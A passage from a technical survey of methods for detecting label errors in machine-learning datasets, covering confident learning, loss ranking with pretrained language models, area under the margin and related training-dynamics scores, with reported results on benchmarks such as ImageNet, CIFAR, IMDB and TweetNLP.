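### Tests on inserted and real errors

Northcutt and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed labels at random, at rates that depended only on the classes involved, and trained an image-recognition network on the result. In the setting where every kind of confusion occurred, the rules performed as follows:

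| Rule | Precision, 20% noise | Recall, 20% noise | Precision, 40% noise | Recall, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-diagonal cells of *C* | 67% | 86% | 78% | 91% |
| Prune by class | 64% | 96% | 76% | 94% |
| Prune by noise rate | 65% | 93% | 82% | 88% |
| Both pruning rules | 67% | 93% | 82% | 87% |

No rule performs best throughout. At 20% noise, about a third of the flagged labels were correct, even though the inserted errors fit the class-conditional assumption exactly and were far more common than errors in most benchmarks.

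With 40% noise concentrated in a few pairs of classes, more than 80% of the estimated entries of the matrix *Q* were within 0.005 of their true values. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the 90 off-diagonal entries averaged only about 0.0044 and more than half were zero.

The thresholds accounted for a small part of the accuracy gained by removing suspect labels before training. With 40% noise, a network reached 60.2% accuracy when trained on all the labels, 83.9% when trained without the labels that differed from the classifier's prediction, and 86.7% when trained without the examples in the off-diagonal cells of *C*.

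The researchers repeated the exercise on the Amazon reviews. Fewer than an estimated 4% of those labels are wrong, so they built a noisier training set of about a million reviews. Confident learning had flagged roughly a quarter of them. Removing suspect labels improved accuracy from 84.4% to about 90% after long training. The set-up favours the method, because the noise was largely labels it had already flagged.

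On the ImageNet training set, the matrix helped reveal overlapping classes. Its largest off-diagonal entry was for 645 images labelled "projectile" that seemed to be missiles. Other large entries paired "tub" with "bathtub", "corn" with "ear", and "maillot" with a second class also called "maillot". Such entries suggest overlapping classes more than careless annotators, and the remedy is to change the class list. In a random sample of 500 flagged images, 58% had some problem, counting wrong labels, overlapping classes and images showing several objects.

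### Ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. Three of the datasets had no separate test set, so they examined all the data in those. For ImageNet, they used the validation set, which researchers commonly treat as a test set.

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" (Northcutt et al., 2021) obtained out-of-sample probabilities with common models and used confident learning to estimate the number of errors in each dataset. It then flagged that many instances, choosing those with the lowest margin between the probability of the given label and the highest probability of any other class. Crowd workers checked all the flagged instances in eight of the datasets and random samples of them in the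 two largest.

Five workers saw each instance independently, next to typical examples of the given class and of the class the model proposed. They could choose the given label, the proposed one, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five chose the given label, the researchers counted it as an error. These were the results:

| Dataset | Contents | Instances | Flagged | Confirmed, of those checked | Estimated error rate |
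|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 75% | 10.12% |
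| 20news | newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

Across the ten test sets, the workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags, and the average error rate was 3.3%. For QuickDraw, the workers rejected 1,870 of 2,500 sampled flagged labels, and the researchers applied that share to all 6.8 million flags to estimate the total number of errors.

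Some of the false flags came from instances that are unusual for their class. One was a photograph cropped to a small part of an old sewing machine, and another showed an aeroplane from inside the cockpit. The workers also made mistakes. They agreed with the model that an animal labelled "tick" was a scorpion, but it was a camel spider, which is neither.

### What counted as an error

The study's definition of an error includes more than labels that break the dataset's own criteria. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, a majority of workers chose the proposed label in 1,428. A majority saw both classes in the picture in another 597 and neither class in 293, and there was no majority in the remaining 598. Counting only the labels with a clear replacement lowers ImageNet's error rate from 5.8% to 2.9%. IMDB's falls from 2.9% to 0.7%, because the workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 reviews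 counted as errors.

IMDB's labels come from the reviewers' own scores, with four or less out of ten counting as negative and seven or more as positive. By that criterion, a gloomy review with a score of eight is correctly labelled "positive", even if all five workers judge the text to be negative. Similarly, the label of a 20news post is the newsgroup where its author posted it. The workers were judging whether the label fits the content. A mismatch matters to a developer who wants a model to recognise content, but it is not an annotator's mistake.

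### Why checking only the flags gives a minimum

The true error rate has two parts:

$$\text{error rate} = \text{flagged share} \times \text{errors among flagged} + \text{unflagged share} \times \text{errors among unflagged}$$

The rates in the table count only errors found among the flagged labels and treat every unflagged label as correct. They are therefore lower bounds under the study's definition of an error, provided the workers judged correctly.

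Northcutt and colleagues had experts review one flagged and one unflagged image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes (66 classes had no flagged image). The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with five for the crowd workers, and looked up unfamiliar classes. At least two experts judged each image and settled any disagreements together. They found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones.

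Flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to have label errors as unflagged ones. But about 89% of the images were unflagged, and the 16% of those with errors made up 14% of the whole validation set. Adding the 6% found earlier, the researchers estimated the true error rate at closer to 20%. On that estimate, flagged images contained less than a third of the errors.

Most of the errors in unflagged images were less clear-cut. In 9.1% of the unflagged images, both labels applied, and in 3.7% neither did. Only 3.2% had a clear replacement label, or about 2.9% of the validation set. Crowd workers had found roughly the same share among the flagged images, so confident learning seems to have missed about half of even these clearer errors. The estimate is rough because it is based on 32 images.

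### Effects on model rankings

Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, because the corrected images were a small part of the test set. The ranking changed greatly on the 1,428 images whose original label had a clear replacement. On these images, NASNet-large ranked first against the original labels but 29th against the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first, matching 82.4% of the corrected labels, compared with 66.3% for NASNet-large.

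Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the annotators' patterns of error more closely, or that developers chose designs partly because they scored well on the uncorrected labels. In either case, a model that does better on a benchmark can be worse at finding the benchmark's errors, as Reiss and colleagues found with CoNLL-2003. The selection of images may also have affected the result, because a ResNet-50 model, a larger relative of ResNet-18, picked the suspect images and proposed the replacement labels. The set could therefore favour models that make similar predictions, although ResNet-50 itself came second.

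The researchers gradually removed correctly labelled images to see how common errors would have to be to change the overall ranking. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when the corrected images made up about 9% of the test instead of 2.9%. They report that on CIFAR-10, the smaller VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 when the share of corrected images rose by 5 percentage points. But the CIFAR-10 result depends on only 18 corrected images, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got seven.

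### The cleanlab software

Northcutt and two colleagues founded Cleanlab, a company based on the method, in 2021. In January 2026 it became part of Handshake, a career network that supplies AI laboratories with people to produce training data (Northcutt, 2026, *Letter from the CEO*). Northcutt said the company's Python package, also called cleanlab, would stay open source under the permissive Apache-2.0 licence.

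Cleanlab has expanded beyond single-label classification and now lists tools for multi-label data, names in text, numerical values, image regions, bounding boxes, and data with several annotators per instance. Version 2.9.0 includes Datalab, which takes a dataset with a model's predicted probabilities and feature representations and reports suspect labels, outliers and other problems.

For ordinary classification, the Cleanlab source code offers seven ways to choose which labels to flag, including the two pruning rules, their intersection, and simple disagreement between the given and predicted labels. By default it prunes by noise rate, whereas Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang preferred to use the count matrix directly. Users can rank flagged instances by the probability of the given label, by the probability margin, or by a score that also reflects how evenly the model spreads its probabilities.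 They can also set a minimum number of instances to keep in each class, so that pruning does not remove every instance of a rare class.

A wrapper called CleanLearning automates the cycle. It runs five-fold cross-validation by default, deletes the flagged instances without a human check, and retrains the classifier on the rest. To make up for the deletions, Cleanlab gives more weight in training to classes whose instances often receive a wrong label. If the method estimates that only 80% of wolves carry the label "wolf", each remaining wolf counts 1.25 times.

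## Ranking by loss: fine-tuned language models as error detectors

A method simpler than confident learning sorts the instances by their loss, and people check the labels from the top of the list down. It has no class thresholds and does not estimate how many labels are wrong, so reviewers have to decide when to stop. These are the top five of the eight instances in the worked example on confident learning, sorted by loss:

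| Rank | Instance | Probability of the given label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

A reviewer with time for two labels would check instances 4 and 8, the same two that confident learning flagged. Next, the reviewer would check instance 3, which confident learning did not count.

Loss ranking assumes that the wrong labels are the least predictable ones and that the model has not memorised them. In the earlier example, annotators label 60% of the wolves photographed in snow "husky". A model that has learned this pattern gives each of these photographs a probability of 0.6 for "husky" and 0.4 for "wolf". The wrong labels then have a loss of 0.51 and the correct ones a loss of 0.92, so reviewers who start with the highest loss would see every correct label on these photographs before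 the first wrong one.

### Why loss can expose labels the model was trained on

Many methods avoid the repeated training that cross-validation requires by training a single model and using its losses on its own training data. They rely on an observation by Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. The researchers replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with random ones and trained small networks on them. Accuracy on validation images peaked before accuracy on the training labels was high, then fell. The networks had first learned patterns shared by many images and only later the individual random labels. Until a network learns a random label, that label tends to have a high loss.

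Correct labels can have a high early loss too. Arpit and colleagues also trained a network 100 times on unaltered data, each time from a different random starting point and for a single epoch (one pass through the training data). The network misclassified some examples in nearly every run.

In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) used early losses to train more accurate models on noisy data. They trained two networks side by side. In each small batch, each network picked the instances with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. The exchange was meant to stop a network from reinforcing its own mistakes. Over the first ten epochs, the share of instances left out rose from zero to the noise rate, which the researchers assumed they knew. When they switched 45% of the labels in each MNIST class to one other class, co-teaching raised test accuracy from 56.5% to 87.6%.

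Language models seem to start memorising wrong labels later, at least when the errors are random. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) studied BERT, which learns from large amounts of unlabelled text before being fine-tuned (trained further) on a labelled task. They fine-tuned it on the names in CoNLL-2003 after randomly permuting up to half of the labels. BERT learned the general patterns quickly, then hardly changed for several epochs before it began to memorise the wrong labels. Sorting the training losses into two clusters identified the permuted labels with an F1 score above 90%. A pretrained image network began memorising at once, and a BERT without pretraining did not show the long plateau.

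*Reason to Rote* (2025) describes something similar in arithmetic. Its language models trained on data that included wrong sums, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. At first the models gave the right answers even to these questions (5485 in this example), but later they memorised the wrong ones.

Models may memorise human errors without this delay. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared real errors in part of CoNLL-2003 with simulated ones that had the same rates of confusion between classes. The model memorised the real errors immediately and the simulated ones later. The examples suggest that this is because human errors are more plausible and more easily repeated. Crowd workers labelled "Swiss" as a location, whereas the simulation labelled "Grand Prix" as one. The original annotators' errors, at a noise level of 5.5%, lowered the model's F1 score on a corrected test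 set from 94.0 to 89.8. Simulated errors at about the same level lowered it only to 93.7.

Rare classes cause false alarms when labels are ranked by loss. Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT needed about 25 examples of a class in CoNLL-2003 before it predicted that class at all. A correct label from a class with ten examples would therefore have a high loss throughout the useful part of training.

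### Setting a threshold with a mixture of two curves

To turn the ranking into flags, one can assume that the losses come from two overlapping groups, one of correct labels and one of wrong labels. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, described each group with a normal distribution:

$$f(\ell) = \pi_c\, N(\ell;\, \mu_c, \sigma_c^2) + \pi_w\, N(\ell;\, \mu_w, \sigma_w^2)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, and each group has a share π, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation finds these six numbers without knowing which labels are wrong. It starts from a guess, computes each instance's probability of belonging to each group, re-estimates the numbers from those probabilities, and repeats. The probability that a label is correct is then

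$$w(\ell) = \frac{\pi_c\, N(\ell;\, \mu_c, \sigma_c^2)}{f(\ell)}$$

Li and colleagues usually treated a label as wrong if this probability was below 0.5. They discarded such labels but kept the images as unlabelled training data.

Suppose that 90% of the labels are correct, with a mean loss of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the wrong ones have a mean loss of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A label with a loss of about 0.81 is then equally likely to be correct or wrong, and a threshold at that point misses only 7% of the errors. If the wrong labels instead have a mean loss of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold moves to about 0.69 and misses 68% of the errors. The algorithm also finds two groups when a dataset has no errors, and the high-loss group then consists of difficult instances with correct labels.

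The groups overlap most when errors follow a pattern. When 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 had class-conditional noise, Li and colleagues' network fitted the wrong labels within the first ten epochs. Most losses were then close to zero, so the mixture could not separate the groups. The researchers added a penalty for confident predictions during those epochs, which spread the losses out.

The shape of the curves matters too. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) used beta distributions, which can be lopsided. Li and colleagues found that these failed under class-conditional noise and switched to normal distributions. But in *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021), beta distributions worked better.

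A better fit does not help when correct and wrong labels have similar losses. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) measured losses from a small classifier that used the fixed features of DINOv2, a pretrained image model. The loss distributions of correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%. The overlap was largest when 40% of the labels were wrong and the errors were concentrated in particular pairs of classes.

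### Loss ranking with a pretrained language model

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, avoided the memorisation problem by ranking only instances outside the training data. Their procedure was short:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on the training split. They used DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT.
2. Repeat with 25 different training settings and keep the model that does best on the validation split, whose labels also contain errors.
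3. Compute the loss of every label in the test or validation split.
4. Have people check the labels in descending order of loss.

In a second version, they averaged the predicted probabilities of the three best models before computing the loss.

They tested it on six datasets. They looked for real errors in the IMDB film reviews and the Amazon product reviews, and paid crowd workers to check the suspected errors. They first fixed the checking procedure that Northcutt and colleagues had used, because some workers had answered too fast to have read the reviews. They added an entry test and hidden questions with known answers, and raised the pay. When the new workers rechecked the labels that confident learning had flagged, the share they counted as errors fell from 55% to 41% for IMDB and from 73% to 51% for Amazon. On a sample of 100 reviews, the new verdicts matched those of experts 72 times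 and the old ones 52 times.

In the other four datasets, the errors came from disagreements between people. Recon is a collection of 1,279 legal documents with labels from both experts and non-experts. TweetNLP contains 26,435 words and symbols from tweets, labelled by part of speech. Experts had labelled it first and crowd workers later, so Chong and colleagues could treat the expert labels as correct and replace some of them with crowd workers' mistakes. They did this in three ways:

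- *Dissenting label*: pick instances at random and use a label from someone who disagreed with the final one.
- *Dissenting worker*: pick one worker and use all of that person's disagreements, then move on to another worker until the noise level is high enough. This imitates an annotator who misunderstood part of the instructions.
- *Crowd majority*: use the label that most crowd workers chose wherever it differs from the expert label.

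The first two methods produced TweetNLP-5, in which 5% of the labels are wrong, and the third produced TweetNLP-M, in which 20% are wrong. SNLI-5 also has 5% wrong labels. It contains pairs of sentences, and each label says whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Most of the wrong labels in SNLI-5 were chosen by two of five annotators, while the other three agreed on a different label.

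The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision. For IMDB and Amazon, they cover only the top of each ranking and assume that 5% of the labels are wrong.

| Dataset | Confident learning | Loss, one model | Loss, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Amazon | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Recon | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| TweetNLP-5 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
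| TweetNLP-M | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| SNLI-5 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Among the 1,310 IMDB labels ranked highest by the three models, workers confirmed 69% as errors, compared with the 41% for confident learning.

Loss ranking clearly outscored confident learning in this comparison, but the two methods used different models. Confident learning used probabilities from much simpler classifiers, such as a two-layer network on TweetNLP and SNLI. When Chong and colleagues applied it to the three language models, it scored 0.68 on TweetNLP-5 and 0.62 on SNLI-5, about the same as loss ranking. On IMDB it flagged 316 labels, almost exactly the 316 with the highest loss, and each list contained 276 errors. On Amazon, loss ranking found 291 errors in 381 labels and confident learning found 260. So most of the improvement came from the language model, and the class thresholds added little.

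Across 13 language models in many configurations, those with a lower loss on the task also found errors with higher precision. Reiss and colleagues found the opposite on CoNLL-2003, where more accurate models flagged fewer of the errors. Ranking by loss suffers less from this problem because it still orders the labels that the model agrees with. The results varied a lot between training runs, even when only the random starting point changed, which is a reason to average several models.

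Chong and colleagues advise against using the method to clean a benchmark that will compare different kinds of models. Reviewers would correct the labels that have high loss under one model, so the benchmark could favour models similar to it.

### What changes when people make the errors

Chong and colleagues also measured how far the losses of wrong labels lie from those of correct ones. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one set of losses would have to shift to match the other:

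| Source of the errors | TweetNLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 5.62 | 5.04 |
| Class-conditional noise | 5.23 | 4.91 |
| Dissenting label | 4.02 | not tested |
| Dissenting worker | 3.44 | not tested |
| Crowd majority | 2.33 | not tested |
| Real errors | not tested | 2.67 |

Both kinds of program-made errors are far easier to detect than human ones. The figure for real errors is probably too high, because workers checked only labels that a model had already flagged, which left out real errors with a low loss.

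The distance is smallest, and the ranking helps least, where many annotators made the same mistake. If reviewers check as many labels as there are errors, the three models find 66% of the errors in TweetNLP-5, compared with 5% for a random selection, and 48% in TweetNLP-M, compared with 20%.

Test accuracy does not reveal the problem when the test labels are as noisy as the training labels. Models trained on the two noisy versions of TweetNLP both reached 89.3% on such labels. On the expert labels, the TweetNLP-5 model scored 92.8% and the TweetNLP-M model only 82.0%. The TweetNLP-5 model had mostly not fit the wrong labels in its training data, while the TweetNLP-M model had learned to reproduce the crowd's mistakes. Larson and Leach expect loss ranking to fail in the same way on the scanned documents of RVL-CDIP, but they tested only confident learning.

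### Scoring labels that are whole texts

Instruction-tuning data, which teach a language model to follow requests, pair each instruction with a model answer. The "label" is then a text, and there is no list of classes. The model does, however, assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) of the given answer. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *DONKII*, combined these into four scores:

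- *Perplexity*: the number *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token.
- *Average probability* of the tokens.
- *Minimum probability*, which is that of the least expected token.
- *Margin*: the highest probability of any other token minus that of the given one, averaged over the answer.

Perplexity and average token probability can rank answers differently. Suppose one answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.01, and another has 0.4 for all four tokens. The first has a perplexity of about 3.5 and the second has 2.5, so the first is more suspicious by perplexity. But their average probabilities are 0.65 and 0.40, so the second is more suspicious by that score. A single surprising token, such as a wrong number in a correct sentence, affects perplexity much more than average probability.

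Weber-Genzel and colleagues averaged each score over the epochs of training and tested it on three datasets with language models of four sizes. Average probability gave the best result on every dataset:

| Dataset | Origin of the errors | Best average precision | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | inserted by a program, such as empty or swapped answers | 84.3% | 50.0% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | corrected by the dataset's reviewers | 48.1% | 34.9% |
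| Alpaca | made by the language model that wrote the data | 55.4% | 45.1% |

Random rankings score high because the test sets contain so many errors. Each best result comes from the model size that scored highest on that dataset, which a user would not know in advance. On Super-Natural Instructions, average probability with the smallest model scored 30.3%, below a random ranking, and perplexity scored below random at every model size.

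One likely reason is that the errors there often affect most of a task, for example when "yes" and "no" are swapped throughout, which makes the wrong answers predictable. Ranking whole tasks by their typical perplexity worked better, with an average precision of 69.3%, although this figure is not directly comparable with those for single instances.

### Ranking handwriting by character error rate

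For handwriting transcriptions, the training loss is a poor guide to errors. The usual loss for handwriting recognition adds up the probabilities of all the ways the characters could line up with the image, so it depends on the length of the line and on uncertainty about where each character sits. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework* (Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranked lines by *character error rate*. This is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's reading into the given transcription, divided by the length of that transcription. If a 40-character transcription needs 14 changes, the rate is 35%.

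They trained a recogniser on each dataset and stopped when its error rate on validation data had not improved for 20 epochs, to limit memorisation. Then they ranked all the lines, including those used for training, and reviewed every line with an error rate above 25%. Among the 50 highest-ranked lines in each test set, reviewers confirmed problems in 90% for Muharaf (historical Arabic manuscripts), 80% for PHTI (Pashto) and 68% for Ajami (West African languages in Arabic script). Across the training, validation and test splits of these datasets, the figures ranged from 68% to 90%. These figures exclude two cleaner datasets because they had fewer than 50 suspicious lines per split.

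Precision at the top of a list says little about how many errors remain. On the Ajami test set, the threshold had this effect:

| Review lines with a rate above | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 69% |
| 25% | 58% | 66% |
| 30% | 74% | 64% |
| 50% | 87% | 52% |
| 80% | 92% | 26% |

The false alarms were mostly lines that are hard to read, with faint or overlapping strokes, dense diacritics or rare symbols. Al-azzawi and colleagues kept these lines in the data.

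Only nine of the 126 confirmed problems in the Muharaf test set were wrong transcriptions. Another 70 were lines in a different script or in numerals, which the researchers excluded because they wanted Arabic-script text. The rest were mainly badly cropped lines, stamps and signatures. Most of the problems that the ranking missed in Ajami and Muharaf were isolated numerals. The recogniser often read these correctly, so its reading matched the transcription and the error rate was low.

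## Using the training record: area under the margin and related scores

A loss ranking works best if the losses are taken after the model has learned most correct labels and before it memorises the wrong ones. A training record makes this timing less critical. Developers can save every instance's logits after each epoch, or save copies of the model at intervals (*checkpoints*), and then compute a score from the entire course of training. A memorised error often shows up in such a record, because the model gave the wrong label a low probability for several epochs before memorising it.

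### Area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average the logit margin over the epochs:

$$\text{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k^{(t)}(x)\Big)$$

Here *y* is the given label, *T* is the number of epochs, and *z*ₖ is the logit of class *k* after epoch *t*. On a graph of the logits over time, the score corresponds to the area between the curve for the given label and the highest of the other curves. A low score suggests that the given label may be wrong.

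Suppose a photograph of a cat carries the label "dog". Training on it raises its logit for "dog", but training on the many similar photographs labelled "cat" works against this, so the margin stays negative for many epochs. A correctly labelled dog has the other dogs on its side. Here are invented margins for both photographs over four epochs:

| Photograph | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Average |
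|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog labelled "dog" | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Cat labelled "dog" | −1.5 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 | −0.75 |

After the fourth epoch the model predicts "dog" for both, so comparing its final predictions with the labels would not distinguish them, but the averages still differ clearly.

Averaging also smooths out chance fluctuations. Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of one correctly labelled and one mislabelled image from CIFAR-10. The curves crossed several times, but their running averages separated after the first few epochs and stayed apart.

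### A threshold from an invented class

Zero is a poor threshold for this score. When 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) were wrong, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had a negative average. Pleiss and colleagues therefore create some errors on purpose and see how they score:

1. Invent an extra class. If the dataset has *N* instances and *c* classes, move *N*/(*c* + 1) randomly chosen instances into it.
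2. Train a network on the altered dataset and record the margins. Stop before the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), to limit memorisation.
3. Find the score that 99% of the instances in the invented class fall below.
4. Flag every other instance at or below that score.
5. Repeat with a different random group, so that the instances moved in the first round can be judged too.

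The images in the invented class have nothing in common, so the network can learn their label only by memorising each one. Their scores should therefore resemble those of real errors. The two shortened training runs take about as long as one normal run.

The threshold fails when errors are frequent and each class is always mislabelled as the same other class. Suppose that 40% of all birds are labelled "dog", and that each of the other nine classes is mislabelled as one other class at the same rate. A network that has learned these frequencies gives every bird a probability of about 1/11 for the invented class and splits the rest 60 to 40 between "bird" and "dog". The logit margin is the log of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, so a bird labelled "dog" has a margin of ln(40/60), or −0.41, while a bird assigned to the invented class has a margin of ln(1/6), or −1.79. The threshold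 is therefore far below the margins of the real errors, and the method misses them.

Pleiss and colleagues found this effect in their own tests with one-directional errors. Precision and recall were high at an error rate of 20%, but recall fell sharply at 30% and 40%. The ranking itself would still work in the bird example, since correctly labelled birds have a margin of +0.41. If more than half of the birds were labelled "dog", the ranking would be reversed. Larson and Leach therefore count this method, along with confident learning and loss ranking, among those that assume errors are rare.

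### What removing the flagged images achieved

The method performed well under uniform noise, with precision and recall consistently at or above 90% when the noise level was high. The hardest cases were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, at low noise levels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, a network trained on all the images misclassified 43.3% of the test set. Training without the flagged images reduced the error to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% of a network trained only on the correct labels.

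Pleiss and colleagues then applied the method to six image collections without adding label errors of their own. The labels in two of the collections, WebVision50 and Clothing100K, came from web searches.

| Training images | Removed | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9% | 49.3% | 48.6% |
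| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| WebVision50 | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| Clothing100K | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |

These results were strong for 2020. Two competing methods that also removed data increased test error on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, test error was lowest when the number of images removed matched the threshold from the invented class, and removing images at random always increased the error.

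The evidence that the flags are accurate is indirect, because it comes from test error rather than from checking the flagged labels. The share of images removed is also a poor estimate of the error rate. The method removed 3% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 13% of the CIFAR-100 training set, while Northcutt and colleagues later found minimum error rates of 0.54% and 5.85% in the corresponding test sets. Many of the removed images were probably labelled correctly but hard to recognise. Pleiss and colleagues suspect that removing ambiguous images helps even when their labels are correct. In one test with added noise, their network did slightly better than one trained on all the correctly labelled images and no others.

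### Confidence, forgetting and gradients

Other scores draw on the same training process but record something else. *Dataset cartography*, which Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of that name, uses two numbers per instance. *Confidence* is the average probability of the given label over the epochs, and *variability* is the standard deviation of that probability. Plotted against each other, they form a map with three regions:

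- *Easy to learn*: high confidence, low variability. Most instances are here.
- *Hard to learn*: low confidence, low variability. The model hardly ever predicts the given label.
- *Ambiguous*: high variability. The word describes the model's behaviour here and does not mean that two labels are valid.

If "cat" and "dog" are the only classes, the margins in the four-epoch example give a confidence of 0.78 for the dog and 0.36 for the mislabelled cat. The cat's variability is also higher (0.34 against 0.24) because the model memorised its label at the end of training. Memorisation can therefore move an error from the hard-to-learn region towards the ambiguous one.

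To turn the map into a flagger, Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a collection of sentences in which the reader chooses between two options for a blank. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the reversed labels by their confidence. On held-out reversed labels it was perfect, but they had reversed only easy-to-learn instances. Then they applied it to the original labels of WinoGrande and of SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, and judged samples themselves without seeing the labels:

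| Dataset | Instances | Flagged | Wrong or ambiguous, flagged | Wrong or ambiguous, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 40,000 | 31 | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 500,000 | 15,000 | 76% | 4% |

Flagged instances are clearly more likely to have problems, but most problems seem to have gone unflagged. If 13% of the unflagged WinoGrande instances have problems, that is about 5,000, compared with some 20 among the flagged ones. The same calculation for SNLI gives roughly 19,000 unflagged problems and 11,000 flagged ones. The samples were small, though, and the counts include ambiguous sentences.

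*Self-influence* comes from the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that an instance calls for in the model's parameters. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn, which estimates how much training on one instance lowered the loss on another. When both are the same instance, the estimate is

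$$\text{self-influence}(x) = \sum_{i} \eta_i \,\lVert \nabla \ell(w_i, x) \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over the saved checkpoints, *w* is the model's parameters at each checkpoint, η is the learning rate, and the last factor is the squared length of the gradient. An instance whose label contradicts the general pattern gets a high score because the model needs large updates from that instance to fit it. For the output layer alone, the gradient grows with the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label. With equal learning rates and features of equal length, the mislabelled cat in the example scores about five times as high as the dog.

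The researchers tested the method on fairly plausible errors. They relabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, giving each the incorrect class that a model trained on the original labels had scored highest. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the errors, so at least 40% of the labels there were wrong. Two older methods placed fewer than half of the errors in their top fifth. The checkpoints also complemented each other. An early one found more mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one found more mislabelled trucks, probably because the model learned the classes at different times.

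*Second-split forgetting* adds a second round of training. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) splits the dataset into two halves and trains a network on the first until it fits every label. Training then continues on the second half alone, and the method records the epoch after which the network never again predicts an instance's given label. The earlier this happens, the more suspicious the label. In a collection of film-review sentences, one of the first labels the network forgot was "negative" for "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly".

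### Late learning as evidence of an error

Three of these scores (area under the margin, confidence and self-influence) depend on the assumption that models learn correct labels earlier or more steadily than wrong ones. Maini and colleagues tested several such measures on datasets with 10% uniform noise. The table gives the chance that each measure ranks a random wrong label above a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.50.

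| Measure | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch at which the label was learned for good | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Share of epochs with the label predicted | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average probability of the label | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Epoch of second-split forgetting | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Learning and forgetting epochs combined | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The time at which a network learns a label is a weak signal on its own. On CIFAR-10, the network learned many wrong labels at the same time as correct ones. Scores averaged over the epochs are much better, and they also usually beat scores from the last epoch in the comparison by Pickler and colleagues. An average over the first round of training beats forgetting time on both CIFAR datasets, although Maini and colleagues write that forgetting time is best everywhere.

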